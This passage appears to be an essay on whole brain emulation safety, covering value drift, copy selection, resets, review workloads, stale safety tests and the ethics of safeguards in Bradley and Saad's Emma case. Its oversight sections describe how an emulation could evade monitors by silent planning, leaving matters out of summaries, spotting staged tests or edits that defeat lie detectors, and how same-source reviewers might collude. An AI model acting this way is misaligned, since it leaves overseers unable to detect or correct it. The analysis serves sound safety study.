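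An emulation that can edit its own motives could wirehead, which means changing itself to feel successful without being so. Sotala imagines an emulation that is stressed because its friends are dying and removes the stress by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive.

By the standards the upload had before the edit, the edit is a mistake, because the upload wanted its friends to live and the edit does nothing for them. It would refuse if it thought the matter through, but people in distress don't always do that, and some drink to forget. Afterwards the upload has no reason to reverse the edit, because it feels fine and the old belief now seems to it a horrible falsehood. Sotala warns that a mind in this state may no longer want to be repaired. The delusion might also spread to other beliefs, since the upload would need to explain why it never hears from its friends.

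An early emulation probably couldn't edit its belief that a friend had died, because nobody would know which connections stored it. It could more easily do something cruder but similarly dangerous, such as turning up a global setting that makes everything feel pleasant. That would take only the level of access needed to simulate a drug.

Sotala notes that changing one's motives can do harm even without wireheading. An emulation might delete its boredom to finish dull accounts. But boredom also helps people notice when work is no longer worth the effort, so the edited emulation might keep polishing the accounts long after anyone needed them.

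Sotala mentions two precautions: formally proving that a change preserves one's goals, or testing the change on copies first. Proof seems infeasible for an emulation, because a brain contains no written statement of its goals that a proof could refer to. Tests on copies could work if the testers check the copies' beliefs against facts, because asking only how the copies feel would favor a deluded one.

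**Selection among copies** can change the values of a whole workforce without changing any individual. Operators who keep the most productive of 1,000 copies also keep whatever traits made it productive. Suppose willingness to break rules has a correlation of 0.2 with output. The most productive copy will typically be 3.24 standard deviations above average in output, so its expected willingness to break rules is $0.2 \times 3.24 \approx 0.65$ standard deviations above average. Ten rounds of selection would raise this to about 6.5 standard deviations if the copies in each round varied as much as before and the correlation held.

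Those are standard deviations among copies of one person, and copies would presumably differ much less than people do. If they differed a tenth as much, ten rounds would still make someone with average respect for rules more willing to break them than about three-quarters of people.

The correlation could also go the other way. Eth cites Hanson's view that at least weak evidence suggests emulations in a competitive economy would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today. Employers value honesty in staff they can't watch. But they would select for profitable behaviour, and Eth accepts that this selection could easily outweigh any care people had taken to choose ethical volunteers.

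### Resetting copies to a tested state

Under Shulman's resets, each copy works only briefly before a fresh copy of a saved state replaces it, so its values have little time to drift. Operators would first examine that state as thoroughly as they could, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software.

The method needs an emulation that accepts deletion, and Shulman thinks some people would. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who took the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Whether operators should ask anyone to accept deletion is a separate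 moral question.

Resets keep values stable, whether those values are good or bad. Shulman points out that billions of copies of one saved state could staff a police force that upheld a democratic constitution, or one that kept a dictatorship in power permanently. A superorganism might start a war that it expected to kill 90 percent of its members, because it could replace them afterwards.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that Shulman seemed to picture a mind's values as a small file that could easily be stored anywhere. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a large mind. As parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson also argues that resets would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that stay in different jobs learn different things,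 and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. An employer that relies on a single version therefore gets a worker that is decent at every job, but perhaps much worse at each than a specialist copy would be.

Operators can reset an emulation's values without knowing where they are, because a reset restores the whole saved state. But since operators can't separate the values from the emulation's knowledge, a reset also erases everything the emulation has learned since that state was saved.

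Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned what a job requires, which would recover part of the loss. Operators could let one copy study for a subjective year under close observation, test it again, and make thousands of short-lived workers from it. Values could then drift only in the copy that studies, which is much easier to watch than thousands of workers. But after forty such years, the workers would be copies of a mind with forty years of new experience, and the original tests would be weak evidence of its values.

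Resets also don't prevent changes in values that come from evidence. If an emulation's work files show that the operators have lied to it, each fresh copy that reads them may turn against the operators for the same reason as the last one. The operators can prevent this only by hiding the files.

Shulman expects operators to strengthen loyalty by training as well. Hanson replies that evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks contracts and property rights would secure most of the benefits of shared values more cheaply. For instance, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Contracts work well in ordinary business, where someone can enforce them, but they are less help with an emulation that might become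 too powerful for anyone to hold to its promises.

### Changing slowly

Operators who want lasting improvements could make them in rounds, with a long period of reflection after each. The emulation would use that time to check whether its values had changed, and perhaps to find safer ways of making the next edit. It could also stop after a modest gain in ability and work on other kinds of AI instead of editing itself further.

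Reflection would take a long time at the speeds an early emulation might reach. At $s = 5$, pausing for a subjective year after each of 70 edits would take 14 calendar years. Pausing after every tenth edit would take about 17 months, but the emulation would then find it hard to tell which of the ten edits had caused a problem.

Competitors might not wait for a developer that makes its edits in slow rounds. Shulman describes a market in which any real gain in productivity lets a group of emulations expand enormously, while groups that fall behind can't afford to exist. In such a market, edits that raise output would spread even if they increased the risk of insanity or changed the emulations' values. Slow rounds therefore require either a single developer with a secure lead or rules that someone can enforce on every developer.

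The emulation would also be judging its edits with a mind that those edits had already changed. If an edit made it slightly less concerned about other people, it might notice the difference and feel comfortable with it. Operators could ask an unedited copy for a second opinion, but the copy might not understand a much cleverer version of itself well enough to give one.

### Growth or drift

Some changes of values are welcome. Most adults are glad that they no longer have the priorities they had at twelve, and few would call that drift. A change counts as drift if the mind, or those who trusted it, would not have approved of it beforehand. We can only guess what a person's earlier self would have approved of, but an emulation's operators could restart a state saved before the change, let it talk to the changed version for a week, and ask whether it approves.

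An earlier version of the emulation might know too little to judge a later one, as a child knows too little to judge adult life, or the later version might be clever enough to talk it into anything. Small changes could also add up, so that each of ten successive versions approves of the next although the first would be horrified by the tenth. Operators would therefore need to consult the first version about each new version.

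The emulation and its operators may also disagree about whether a change in its values is good. A soldier who comes to believe that a war is wrong may be very glad of the change, while their commander sees it as disloyal. If an emulation decided after long thought that it shouldn't work for its operators, this would count as drift under the definition from the operators' point of view, even if the original person would have been proud of the decision.

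Byrnes thinks people sometimes ask for too much certainty here, since each generation hands the world to the next without knowing what it will decide, and hopes that good dispositions will be enough. The 2026 essay's defender answered that people can accept this because their successors are human and so have human values, whereas they have no such assurance about a mind designed from scratch. An emulation is much like a human successor if it has only learned and aged, but it may not be after seventy edits.

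Eth hopes that a group of emulations from many cultures would come to embody what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Faster hardware would speed up the emulations' thinking, but it wouldn't make them more like the people they wished they were, and an edit chosen to increase their output could make them less so.

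An experiment could at least show whether a change of values came from evidence or from editing. Suppose an edited emulation concludes that promises to slower minds don't matter. The operators could start 100 unedited copies from the original saved state and give them the same books, problems and amount of subjective time. If 90 of them reached the same conclusion, the edits would probably not be the cause, and the operators would have learned that the person they chose was prone to this view. If only two or three did, the edits would be the likely cause, and the operators would have good reason to go back to the earlier version.

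## Why the operators could lose control

An emulation that kept exactly the values of the original person could still want something its operators would refuse. They would then have to notice and stop it, and many people doubt that they could. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, fast hardware and repeated copying could turn one uploaded brain into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers", and humanity would probably fail to keep up. The worry can be written as an argument:

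1. The emulation has aims of its own.
2. Some of those aims conflict with what the operators want.
3. It can raise its own abilities, or it has more time to think than the operators have.
4. The operators can oversee it only if they understand what it is doing and react in time.
5. So their oversight weakens as its abilities or its thinking time grow.

This conclusion is more modest than the "doomsday" argument about AI that the philosopher John Danaher sets out in a post for IEET, a technology think tank. He argues that an entity vastly more powerful than people, with goals that contradict theirs, would probably bring doom. The argument above doesn't establish how powerful the emulation becomes or whether anyone is harmed. Danaher also warns that listing a machine's advantages proves little unless they are the right kind. For example, an emulation that can do a year's mathematics overnight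 is far ahead of its operators, but that ability may not help it do anything they have forbidden.

### Testing the premises

A faithful emulation would have aims because it would keep those of the person it copied. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the human origin of emulations as an advantage. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), his first reason for thinking them safer than other AI is that people have long experience of predicting other people. But an emulation would have the same experience, so it could also predict its operators. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that human motives may include aggression and a desire for power.

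Some conflict with the operators is also very likely. An emulation might want to keep running after its project ends, talk to its family, or refuse an edit. Precautions such as constant surveillance and the routine deletion of copies could make this worse, because they would give almost anyone a grievance. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the danger of AI threatening people interacts with the danger of mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration, which makes it very hard to avoid both.

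The conflict has to be serious enough for the emulation to act on it, though, and most employees who disagree with their employer never sabotage anything. *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* (Wong, 2024), written for the pro-emulation group Carboncopies, argues that human motivation is too fickle for a long plot. It argues that people rarely stay angry for more than a few days, and that an emulation with centuries to plan would get bored and want to do something more enjoyable.

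That argument is reasonable for hatred. It is less convincing for a wish to avoid deletion, which every approaching deadline would renew, or for a sincere belief that the operators are doing wrong. A plot might also take weeks rather than centuries, and boredom wouldn't stop an emulation that can remove it by editing its own code.

The premise about ability and time is doubtful for the first emulation, which would probably run at no more than about five times human speed and wouldn't know which edits to make to its own code. At that speed, it would experience 50 minutes in the ten it took an operator to fetch a colleague. The operators would be at a disadvantage, but they could still keep control. Wong is right that a hundred clones of someone who can't do calculus still can't do calculus, but they could watch more things and finish more work than one person could. The premise is more plausible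 for later emulations on better hardware.

The weakest premise is that oversight depends on the operators keeping up, because they can make the emulation wait. Suppose it works at speed $s$, then stops until a reviewer has checked everything it did. If the reviewer gets through the work $r$ times as fast as a person would produce it, the overall speed is

$$s_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{r}}$$

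With $r = 10$, an emulation at $s = 100$ has an overall speed of 9.1, and one at $s = 1{,}000$ reaches only 9.9. Reviewers working in shifts, one at a time, can therefore keep up with an emulation of any speed, but the operators lose nearly all the speed they paid for. At $s = 100$, the emulation would sit idle on extremely expensive hardware 91 percent of the time. Operators with competitors would be tempted to let it run without waiting for review.

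Waiting gives the operators time but doesn't help them understand work that is too difficult for them. A reviewer who can't follow a proof today won't necessarily follow it after a month. So the argument that operators could lose control is stronger for an emulation that has made itself much cleverer than for one that is only fast.

### How much there is to review

Suppose the operators don't make the emulation wait. Running without pause at $s = 100$, it produces $168 \times 100 = 16{,}800$ subjective hours of work a week. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and reads at ten times the emulation's subjective pace covers 400 of them, so reading everything takes 42 reviewers. In general, the number of reviewers for one emulation is

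$$n = \frac{168\,s}{40\,r} = 0.42\,s$$

for $r = 10$.

| Arrangement | Human reviewers |
|---|---|
| $s = 100$, reading everything | 42 |
| the same, but the emulation sleeps a third of the time | 28 |
| $s = 100$, when checking takes as long as doing the work | 420 |
| $s = 100$, reading a random tenth | about 4 |
| $s = 100$, reading summaries a fiftieth as long | about 1 |
| $s = 5$, reading everything | about 2 |

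The assumption that people can review work at ten times the emulation's pace is reasonable for prose, since people read much faster than they write. It's too optimistic for software or mathematics, where finding a subtle mistake can take longer than making it.

Even so, 42 reviewers are affordable. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour, so 42 would cost $336,000 a week. The memo's central estimate for running an emulation at only human speed is $6.7 million a week.

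The harder problem is that 42 people reading separate pieces of the record might all miss something that one person reading the whole record would notice. A plan spread over a subjective month could appear to each of them as a few odd remarks. The reviewers would also always be behind, because reading one subjective hour of work takes six minutes, during which the emulation works for another ten subjective hours. Smaller pieces would shorten the delay, but each reviewer would then understand even less of the whole.

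The operators would see only what the emulation said, wrote and did. If it planned silently, the plan would exist only as activity in simulated neurons, which nobody knows how to read.

Reviewing a random sample of the emulation's record is more likely to catch a long project than a short one. If reviewers read a tenth of the record and a forbidden project takes up 30 separate hours, they have a 96 percent chance of reading at least one of those hours. If the project takes only one hour, the chance is 10 percent. Reviewers also have to recognise what they are reading. If they would notice something wrong in only one such hour out of five, their chance of catching the 30-hour project falls to 45 percent, and they might catch it only after it was over.

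**Summaries** cut the reading to roughly one person's work, but whoever writes them chooses what to mention. An emulation with something to hide would leave it out. Reviewers could compare random summaries with the full record, but this, like sampling, would probably miss a single omission. The operators could have another AI system write the summaries, but then they would have to trust that system.

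Emulated reviewers running at the same speed remove the backlog. At $s = 100$, a reviewer who works 40 of every 168 subjective hours can read 40,000 subjective hours of work in a calendar week, more than twice what one emulation produces. Because reviewers and emulations speed up together, each emulation needs 0.42 of a reviewer at any $s$, which adds about 42 percent to the hardware bill. At $s = 100$, the time needed to read a subjective hour of work falls from six minutes to under four seconds.

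The operators then have to decide whether they can trust the reviewers. A reviewer copied from the same person as the emulation it reviews will probably find the same excuses convincing, and it faces deletion too. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of siding with the emulation. Three reviewers copied from one person would all side with it about 10 percent of the time, whereas three copied from different people, deciding independently, would all do so once in a thousand times.

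Shulman describes a similar arrangement for treaties between countries that don't trust each other. Joint teams would include copies from each side, and any member could raise the alarm on its own. Their messages would be short and public, so they couldn't contain codes. The teams would also return regularly to a saved state, so neither side's monitors could take the other's secrets home.

Operators could copy most of this, but frequent resets would make reviewers worse at spotting slow changes. A reviewer that starts afresh every subjective day can learn that the emulation sounded different last month only from its predecessors' notes. Mixed teams also don't help if the emulation's complaint is valid, because reviewers from different backgrounds might all honestly conclude that the operators are mistreating it.

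### Why safety tests go out of date

Operators would have less need to read everything if they had already tested the emulation and found it trustworthy. If it resisted all of 1,000 staged temptations, the statistical rule of three would let them be 95 percent confident that it gives in less than 0.3 percent of the time. But the rule assumes that later temptations resemble the staged ones and that the same emulation faces them, and neither assumption is safe once the emulation edits itself.

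An engineer who changes one module of an ordinary program can often retest just that module and whatever uses it. Nobody knows how far the effects of an edit spread in a brain, so the operators would have to repeat all the tests. In the earlier example, where 70 edits doubled an emulation's ability in 420 days, a week of testing after each edit would add 490 days. If the operators let the emulation keep editing itself during a week of testing, with $s = 100$ and one edit per subjective week, it would be 100 edits ahead by the time they had the results. They could run the tests on fast copies, but people would still have to judge the answers.

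Greater ability can also make a test unreliable, even if the operators repeat it exactly. The original emulation may have resisted a temptation because it saw no way to gain from giving in, and a cleverer version might see one. The cleverer version might also recognise which situations the operators had staged, in which case a good score would show only that it knew what they wanted to see.

Tests of activity inside the emulated brain could also fail. For example, researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the original emulation lies. If an edit to its memory moved that activity elsewhere, their lie detector would miss its lies. Edits the emulation made only to do its job better would make its old test results just as unreliable as edits meant to deceive.

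### Whether emulation would be safer sooner

The number and speed of the emulations that operators have to oversee at first will depend on the computers available when the method starts to work. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research advances. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

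djbinder's estimates show how much the date could matter. A forecast cited in the memo puts the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips. At 20,000 chips each, all of it together could run 2,000 emulations at about human speed, and 1 percent of it could run 20. If the stock doubled every two years for twenty years, the world could run about two million. Regulators could interview 20 emulations individually and spend years deciding what to do about them, but they couldn't do that with a population that reached a million in its first year.

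In Sandberg's 2014 model, how much warning people get depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. If it is hardware, emulations of small animals would already work while a human one was still unaffordable, so people would have plenty of warning. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades when the field seemed stuck. The model is a poor guide to which is more likely, because the results depend heavily on the data used for computing costs. Hardware comes last in most scenarios with Sandberg's preferred data, but with an older dataset it comes last in only 32 percent and neuroscience in 51 percent.

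If djbinder's hardware estimates are right, enough chips already exist to run a human emulation. The scan and the neuroscience are still decades away, so emulations would arrive with less warning and more spare computing power than if hardware were the last requirement to be met. Each year of delay adds to that surplus.

That supports hurrying, but hurrying may not be practical. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations, if anyone ever makes them, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before then would bring it forward by only about a week, because AI would later redo most of the work.

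Rushing is also risky. Scientific American suggests there is a case for delaying the underlying research until people know whether uploading is a good idea, although it acknowledges that brain imaging and neuroscience have many other benefits. Hardware will improve in the meantime, so a delay would help only if people used it to prepare, and would otherwise make things worse.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Despite the argument for a gradual arrival, a larger initial population would probably help because it would be more varied. If researchers had stored scans of 500 people by the time they learned how to run one, 500 different people could start at about the same time,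 so the first emulations wouldn't all be copies of one person or belong to one owner. Operators could also recruit reviewers who weren't copies of the emulation they were reviewing. In Sandberg's model, a late breakthrough in scanning may instead leave a few brains as the templates for many emulations.

People who scan brains without understanding them may not know what to record. djbinder warns that a scan could miss a chemical marker that turns out to be essential, and since scanning destroys the brain, nobody could go back for it. Five hundred people might have died, or given up their preserved brains, for useless scans. Price also limits the variety of people who could be scanned. djbinder estimates that one human scan with today's best methods would cost about $4 billion.

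One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supports part of this order of work, calling brain-wiring maps good for AI safety. The commenter would judge each emulation project separately, by what it lets people build. Wiring maps may well be less useful to AI companies than a theory of how brains learn, so scanning first might at least give those companies less they can use.

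### Whether computing power can be protected

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends heavily on computer security. If owners can enforce their rights over processor time, they consider emulation comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries. That makes sense, because whoever stole enough computing power could use it to run large numbers of emulated workers, engineers or spies. One of their paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

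Their advice on openness also depends on whether computers can be secured. If they can, publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer, presumably because more people could find faults and no project could get far ahead. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publication may be more dangerous, since anyone with stolen hardware could use the software. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think computers can be secured.

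*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses an analogy with AI safety research to raise a different problem with openness. Publishing AI safety research speeds up dangerous AI, but keeping it secret leaves a small, isolated group to solve a problem that is probably too hard for it. Good computer security doesn't help with this, because the project would be sharing the knowledge deliberately.

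People have stolen processor time for decades. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010) describes networks of hijacked computers, some with millions of machines, that criminals used for spam and fraud. Such a network would be nearly useless for running an emulation, because the chips running it have to exchange signals constantly. An emulation running at human speed takes 10,000 steps a second, and light travels 30 kilometres in one step, so machines scattered over several continents couldn't exchange signals in time.

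A thief would need about 20,000 connected data-centre chips for long enough to get useful work from the emulation. The chips cost about $40,000 an hour, so their owner would soon notice the loss. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition therefore seems likely to hold for the first emulations, but it would become doubtful if later ones could run on a few cheap machines. Better AI could help both attackers and defenders, so it might shift the balance either way. Files are harder to protect than processor time because the owner still has the original after a thief copies it, and operators can't count on keeping a valuable file secret for decades.

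### Three different threats

**The emulation acting alone** is the case the numbered argument describes. In the extreme version that Shulman takes from Bostrom, an emulation sets off an intelligence explosion and imposes objectionable values on the world. Wong expects any such attempt to be conspicuous, because it would require enormous amounts of electricity and suspicious quantities of hardware. That is a good reason to doubt that an early emulation could secretly run elsewhere, but it doesn't apply to one that stays where it is and spends part of its day on its own project, which would use no extra electricity. Such an emulation could still do harm through its work or advice.

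**Operators misusing the emulation** becomes a greater threat with better control, because the emulation does exactly what they tell it. Shulman suggests that a state staffed by loyal copies could have one copy for each of its other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. The emulation might also be a victim. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* fears that owners could abuse emulations on private servers without anyone finding out. The commenter also doubts that governments would protect emulations for long, because emulations, unlike citizens, could not revolt.

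An employee's conscience normally gives an organisation some protection against criminal orders. Operators can weaken that protection if they can restart an emulation from a saved state. Suppose an emulation would refuse a certain order 99 times in 100, depending on its mood and how the operators word the order. If they restart it from the same state 100 times and vary the wording, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one copy will agree. They can then delete the copies that refused, and the one that agreed will not know about them.

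**Outsiders who stole the emulation** would become its operators, and the original operators' rules wouldn't bind them. The owners couldn't undo the theft by switching off their own copy. djbinder estimates that the state of the synapses alone takes up three to five petabytes. Copying it over a ten-gigabit connection would take four to seven weeks, which gives defenders some chance to notice. A thief would also need the hardware to run the emulation, so the first thieves would probably be governments and large companies.

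According to the science-fiction thread, if other AI arrives well before emulations, it would probably find an uploaded human easy to hack or enslave. That order now looks very likely. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement, including by copies of other emulations. An emulation would have good reason to help its operators guard against thieves, even if it disagreed with them about nearly everything else.

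A precaution against one of these threats can increase another. Outside inspectors with full access could discover that a company was abusing its emulations, but each inspector would be one more person who could leak a saved state. Barring all outsiders would make theft harder, but then nobody outside the company would know how it was treating its emulations.

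## Safeguards and what they do to the emulation

Operators who fear losing control of an emulation could restrict it in several ways. Each restriction makes the emulation less useful, and most would seriously wrong it if it is a person.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | What the operators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on speed | the emulation plans faster than people can respond | fast results, and cheaper thinking on the same chips |
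| No write access to its own code | harmful edits, including edits to its own motives | improvements and repairs it could have made itself |
| Confinement | the emulation copies itself elsewhere or acts on the outside world | fresh information, and any job that involves dealing with outsiders |
| Monitoring | secret projects | the reviewers' time |
| Restoring earlier states | gradual changes in values | everything it has learned since |
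| Erasing memories | plans that take a long time to prepare | the knowledge that long projects need |
| Gradual release of abilities | a sudden jump in ability that nobody has tested | time, while rivals may not wait |

Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative principles, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) reports that Eric Mandelbaum doubts this, because consciousness might depend on how brains convert signals between electrical and chemical form, which a program might not reproduce. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to assign at least a 50 percent chance that an emulation is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1 percent chance that its interests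 matter as much as a human's.

### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad use an imagined emulation called Emma to show what the safeguards might do in combination. In their story, AI systems cause a series of disasters in the late 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the best one of 2030. By 2080, brain emulation looks like the most promising way to build general AI within the rules. A company called OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and makes Emma from their averaged data. At first she has no coherent thoughts, so OpenMind adjusts her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and after another million or so, she can think clearly.

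OpenMind then tests Emma's safety by putting her in staged situations without telling her, often tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also regularly erases her memory when she has behaved well, so that she has no chance to form subversive plans. Between tasks, it returns her to the states in which she works best. For office work, this is often a state in which she believes she has just had a nap and a pleasant holiday.

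OpenMind also reshapes her goals. A largely automated process causes her stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. The company puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her new goals survive, gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values, and stunts her capacity for self-improvement. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Copies of Emma then go through about 10 billion subjective years of further tests, including fake chances to conspire against humanity. OpenMind finally puts her on the market, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

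Six of the ten wrongs the story illustrates come directly from the safeguards: destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, confinement and stunting. The other four are creating Emma for such a purpose, making her suffer, exploiting her labour, and denying her a vote, property and any other say in her circumstances. OpenMind would also have to show that it had not overlooked another wrong, which would be difficult because a mind unlike ours might suffer in ways that people can't imagine.

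The argument runs as follows:

1. Emma probably has interests that matter as much as a human's.
2. Treating a human as OpenMind treats her would be deeply wrong without a very strong justification.
3. Making an emulation safe by foreseeable methods is likely to involve much of this treatment.
4. So there is a strong presumption against creating such emulations, and developers should wait until they can avoid these wrongs or justify them.

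Bradley and Saad don't conclude that people should release emulations without making them safe, or that an ethical method is impossible. They don't predict that a typical emulation would go through everything Emma does. The worst parts of her treatment happen because she starts as an incoherent average of thousands of people. An accurate copy of one sane adult could think clearly from the start and wouldn't need millions of years of adjustment, though it would still face confinement, surveillance and deletion. However, if Schons is right that the first emulations will combine data from many brains, they may begin more like Emma.

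### What speed does to the scale of a wrong

Fitting 10 million subjective years into just under two calendar years requires a speed-up factor above 5 million, or many copies. At $s = 5$, it would take a million copies. At 20,000 chips each, they would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. If the stock doubled every two years, it would reach that size in about 18 years, so the figure isn't absurd for a story set in 2080.

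Ten million years is about 125,000 human lifetimes of 80 years, and the later group tests add 125 million more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being someone gains from a longer life. The same should apply to suffering.

Suppose an engineer leaves Emma in a simulated bereavement during a one-hour lunch break. If she is a single emulation running at 5 million times human speed, she grieves for 570 years. If she is a million copies running at $s = 5$, each grieves for five hours. The total is the same, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of one program contain twice as much experience as one run. Most people would probably consider the 570 unbroken years much worse, since a person can recover from five hours of grief. In both cases, a mistake that would be minor in an ordinary laboratory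 causes enormous suffering before anyone notices it.

Because of these numbers, Bradley and Saad think their argument holds even if it is very doubtful that Emma is conscious. If there is only a 1 percent chance that her interests matter like a human's, the expected amount of mistreatment in the 10-million-year stage is still 100,000 years. A 1 percent chance is not very small, and nobody would let an airline impose a risk that high on its passengers. The argument therefore differs from those that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number, which some people distrust.

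### Which restrictions a person could accept

A cap on speed is probably the mildest safeguard, and it might benefit the emulation. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulations can hardly take part in social life if they run much faster or slower than everyone else. To enjoy human rights, they would need to be able to interact with people in real time. A cap at human speed would allow that, but it would not reduce the danger from large numbers of copies. If the project had a fixed end date, the emulation would also experience less time before it ended.

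In *Random Rights Are Bad*, Hanson objects to making real-time speed a right. If running costs are proportional to speed, an emulation that can afford only a thousandth of human speed would get no life at all under this rule. A commenter suggests that emulations could waive the right. This would help emulations that negotiate their own terms, but an emulation can't waive a right freely if its operators control everything. The objection is also weaker for early emulations, because they would need most of their chips to hold their memory, so running slowly would save little.

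Like people, an emulation without write access can't rewrite its own brain, but it is at a disadvantage because its operators can. Hanson's post quotes a list of rights from the writer George Dvorsky that includes full access to one's own source code and protection from unwanted changes to it. The protection is much safer to grant than the access, though it would stop operators from correcting a fault that the emulation wanted to keep. Bostrom and Shulman would give an earlier saved state of the emulation a veto over edits.

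Confinement is harder to defend. Bradley and Saad compare it to imprisoning an innocent person, which is wrong however much freedom the prisoner has inside. Sandberg adds that contact within a virtual world isn't enough for equal citizenship, because that world depends on the physical one. The prison comparison may be slightly too strict, since many people accept that a state may quarantine a healthy-looking traveller who might carry a deadly disease, if the stay is short and comfortable. But a quarantine ends after a known period, and nobody knows of a test that would prove an emulation safe. The operators would also have created the danger themselves.

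Monitoring could be more intrusive than anything a prisoner experiences, because operators can record an emulation's brain activity as well as its behaviour. They may also do it secretly, since they want to know how the emulation behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to protect privacy in which a digital inspector gets full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of the inspection. The operators would have to trust this verdict without seeing the evidence. If the inspector were itself a person, protecting the emulation's privacy would mean repeatedly erasing that person's memory.

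Restoring an emulation to an earlier state erases whatever it has experienced since. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called such losses "partial deaths" that don't seem as bad as ordinary ones. Their severity presumably depends on how much is lost. Losing an afternoon is minor, but losing twenty years and every friendship made in them is much closer to dying. Deleting a copy entirely leaves nobody to restore, and Bradley and Saad regard it as destroying a person.

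OpenMind can delete a single belief from Emma's mind, but operators of an early emulation couldn't find one belief among its connections, so in practice they would erase memories by restoring a whole saved state. Restoring it might not prevent subversive plans. An emulation with the same values in the same situation may well begin the same plan after every reset, and a plan that takes only a day would still succeed. Erasure also leaves the emulation unable to complain about past mistreatment or refuse it the next time, and deprives honest managers of their best witness against abusive staff.

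Gradual release of abilities has human equivalents, such as a probationary driving licence. Bradley and Saad call it stunting because OpenMind does it for safety rather than for Emma's benefit, and they argue that letting her develop an ability later doesn't undo the wrong of withholding it now. This seems the weakest of their charges. Adults often accept limits while they prove they won't endanger others. The limits become harder to accept if nobody says what would count as proof, or if the reviews take too long. At $s = 1{,}000$, an emulation that kept running during a 30-day review would wait 82 subjective years for the result.

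*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction, but recommends reversible edits and as little deletion as possible. By that standard, pausing and storing an emulation is much easier to justify than deleting it, and protects the operators almost as well, although a stored copy could still be stolen.

### Defences of Emma's treatment

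OpenMind might argue that Emma's life is good overall and that, without the safety testing, she would never have existed. It could give her large amounts of pleasure to make sure her life is good. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most people buy cheap meat rather than meat from animals that had good lives. They also deny that pleasure would erase the wrong, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. Pleasure given to later copies also can't make up for what happened to earlier ones that no longer exist.

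Bostrom and Shulman offer a partial answer to the problem of the earlier copies. They suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them for safety restrictions once the danger has passed, and think it might be worth spending about 0.1 percent of the cost of running the systems on storage. For an emulation at djbinder's central price, that is about $350,000 a year. If storage cost $20 a terabyte and each state took up four petabytes, this would pay for about four states a year, far too few for an emulation that operators reset every day.

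They also propose a method that needs less storage: keeping only enough information to reconstruct each final state exactly. For an emulation, this would mean saving the starting state and a record of every input and random number. But reconstructing the emulation's state at the end of a miserable year would require running the year again. They hold that each run adds experience, so the emulation would have to suffer through that year a second time before it could be compensated.

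OpenMind could also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise develop emulations first and treat them worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would create the race they feared. They think the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race. Bostrom and Shulman worry instead that the most ethical developers could adopt such burdensome rules that they fall behind, and they prefer rules that many developers adopt together. Without such shared rules, OpenMind's argument depends on whether a rival is close behind and would treat emulations worse. OpenMind would find that hard to show because it is the clear leader in its field.

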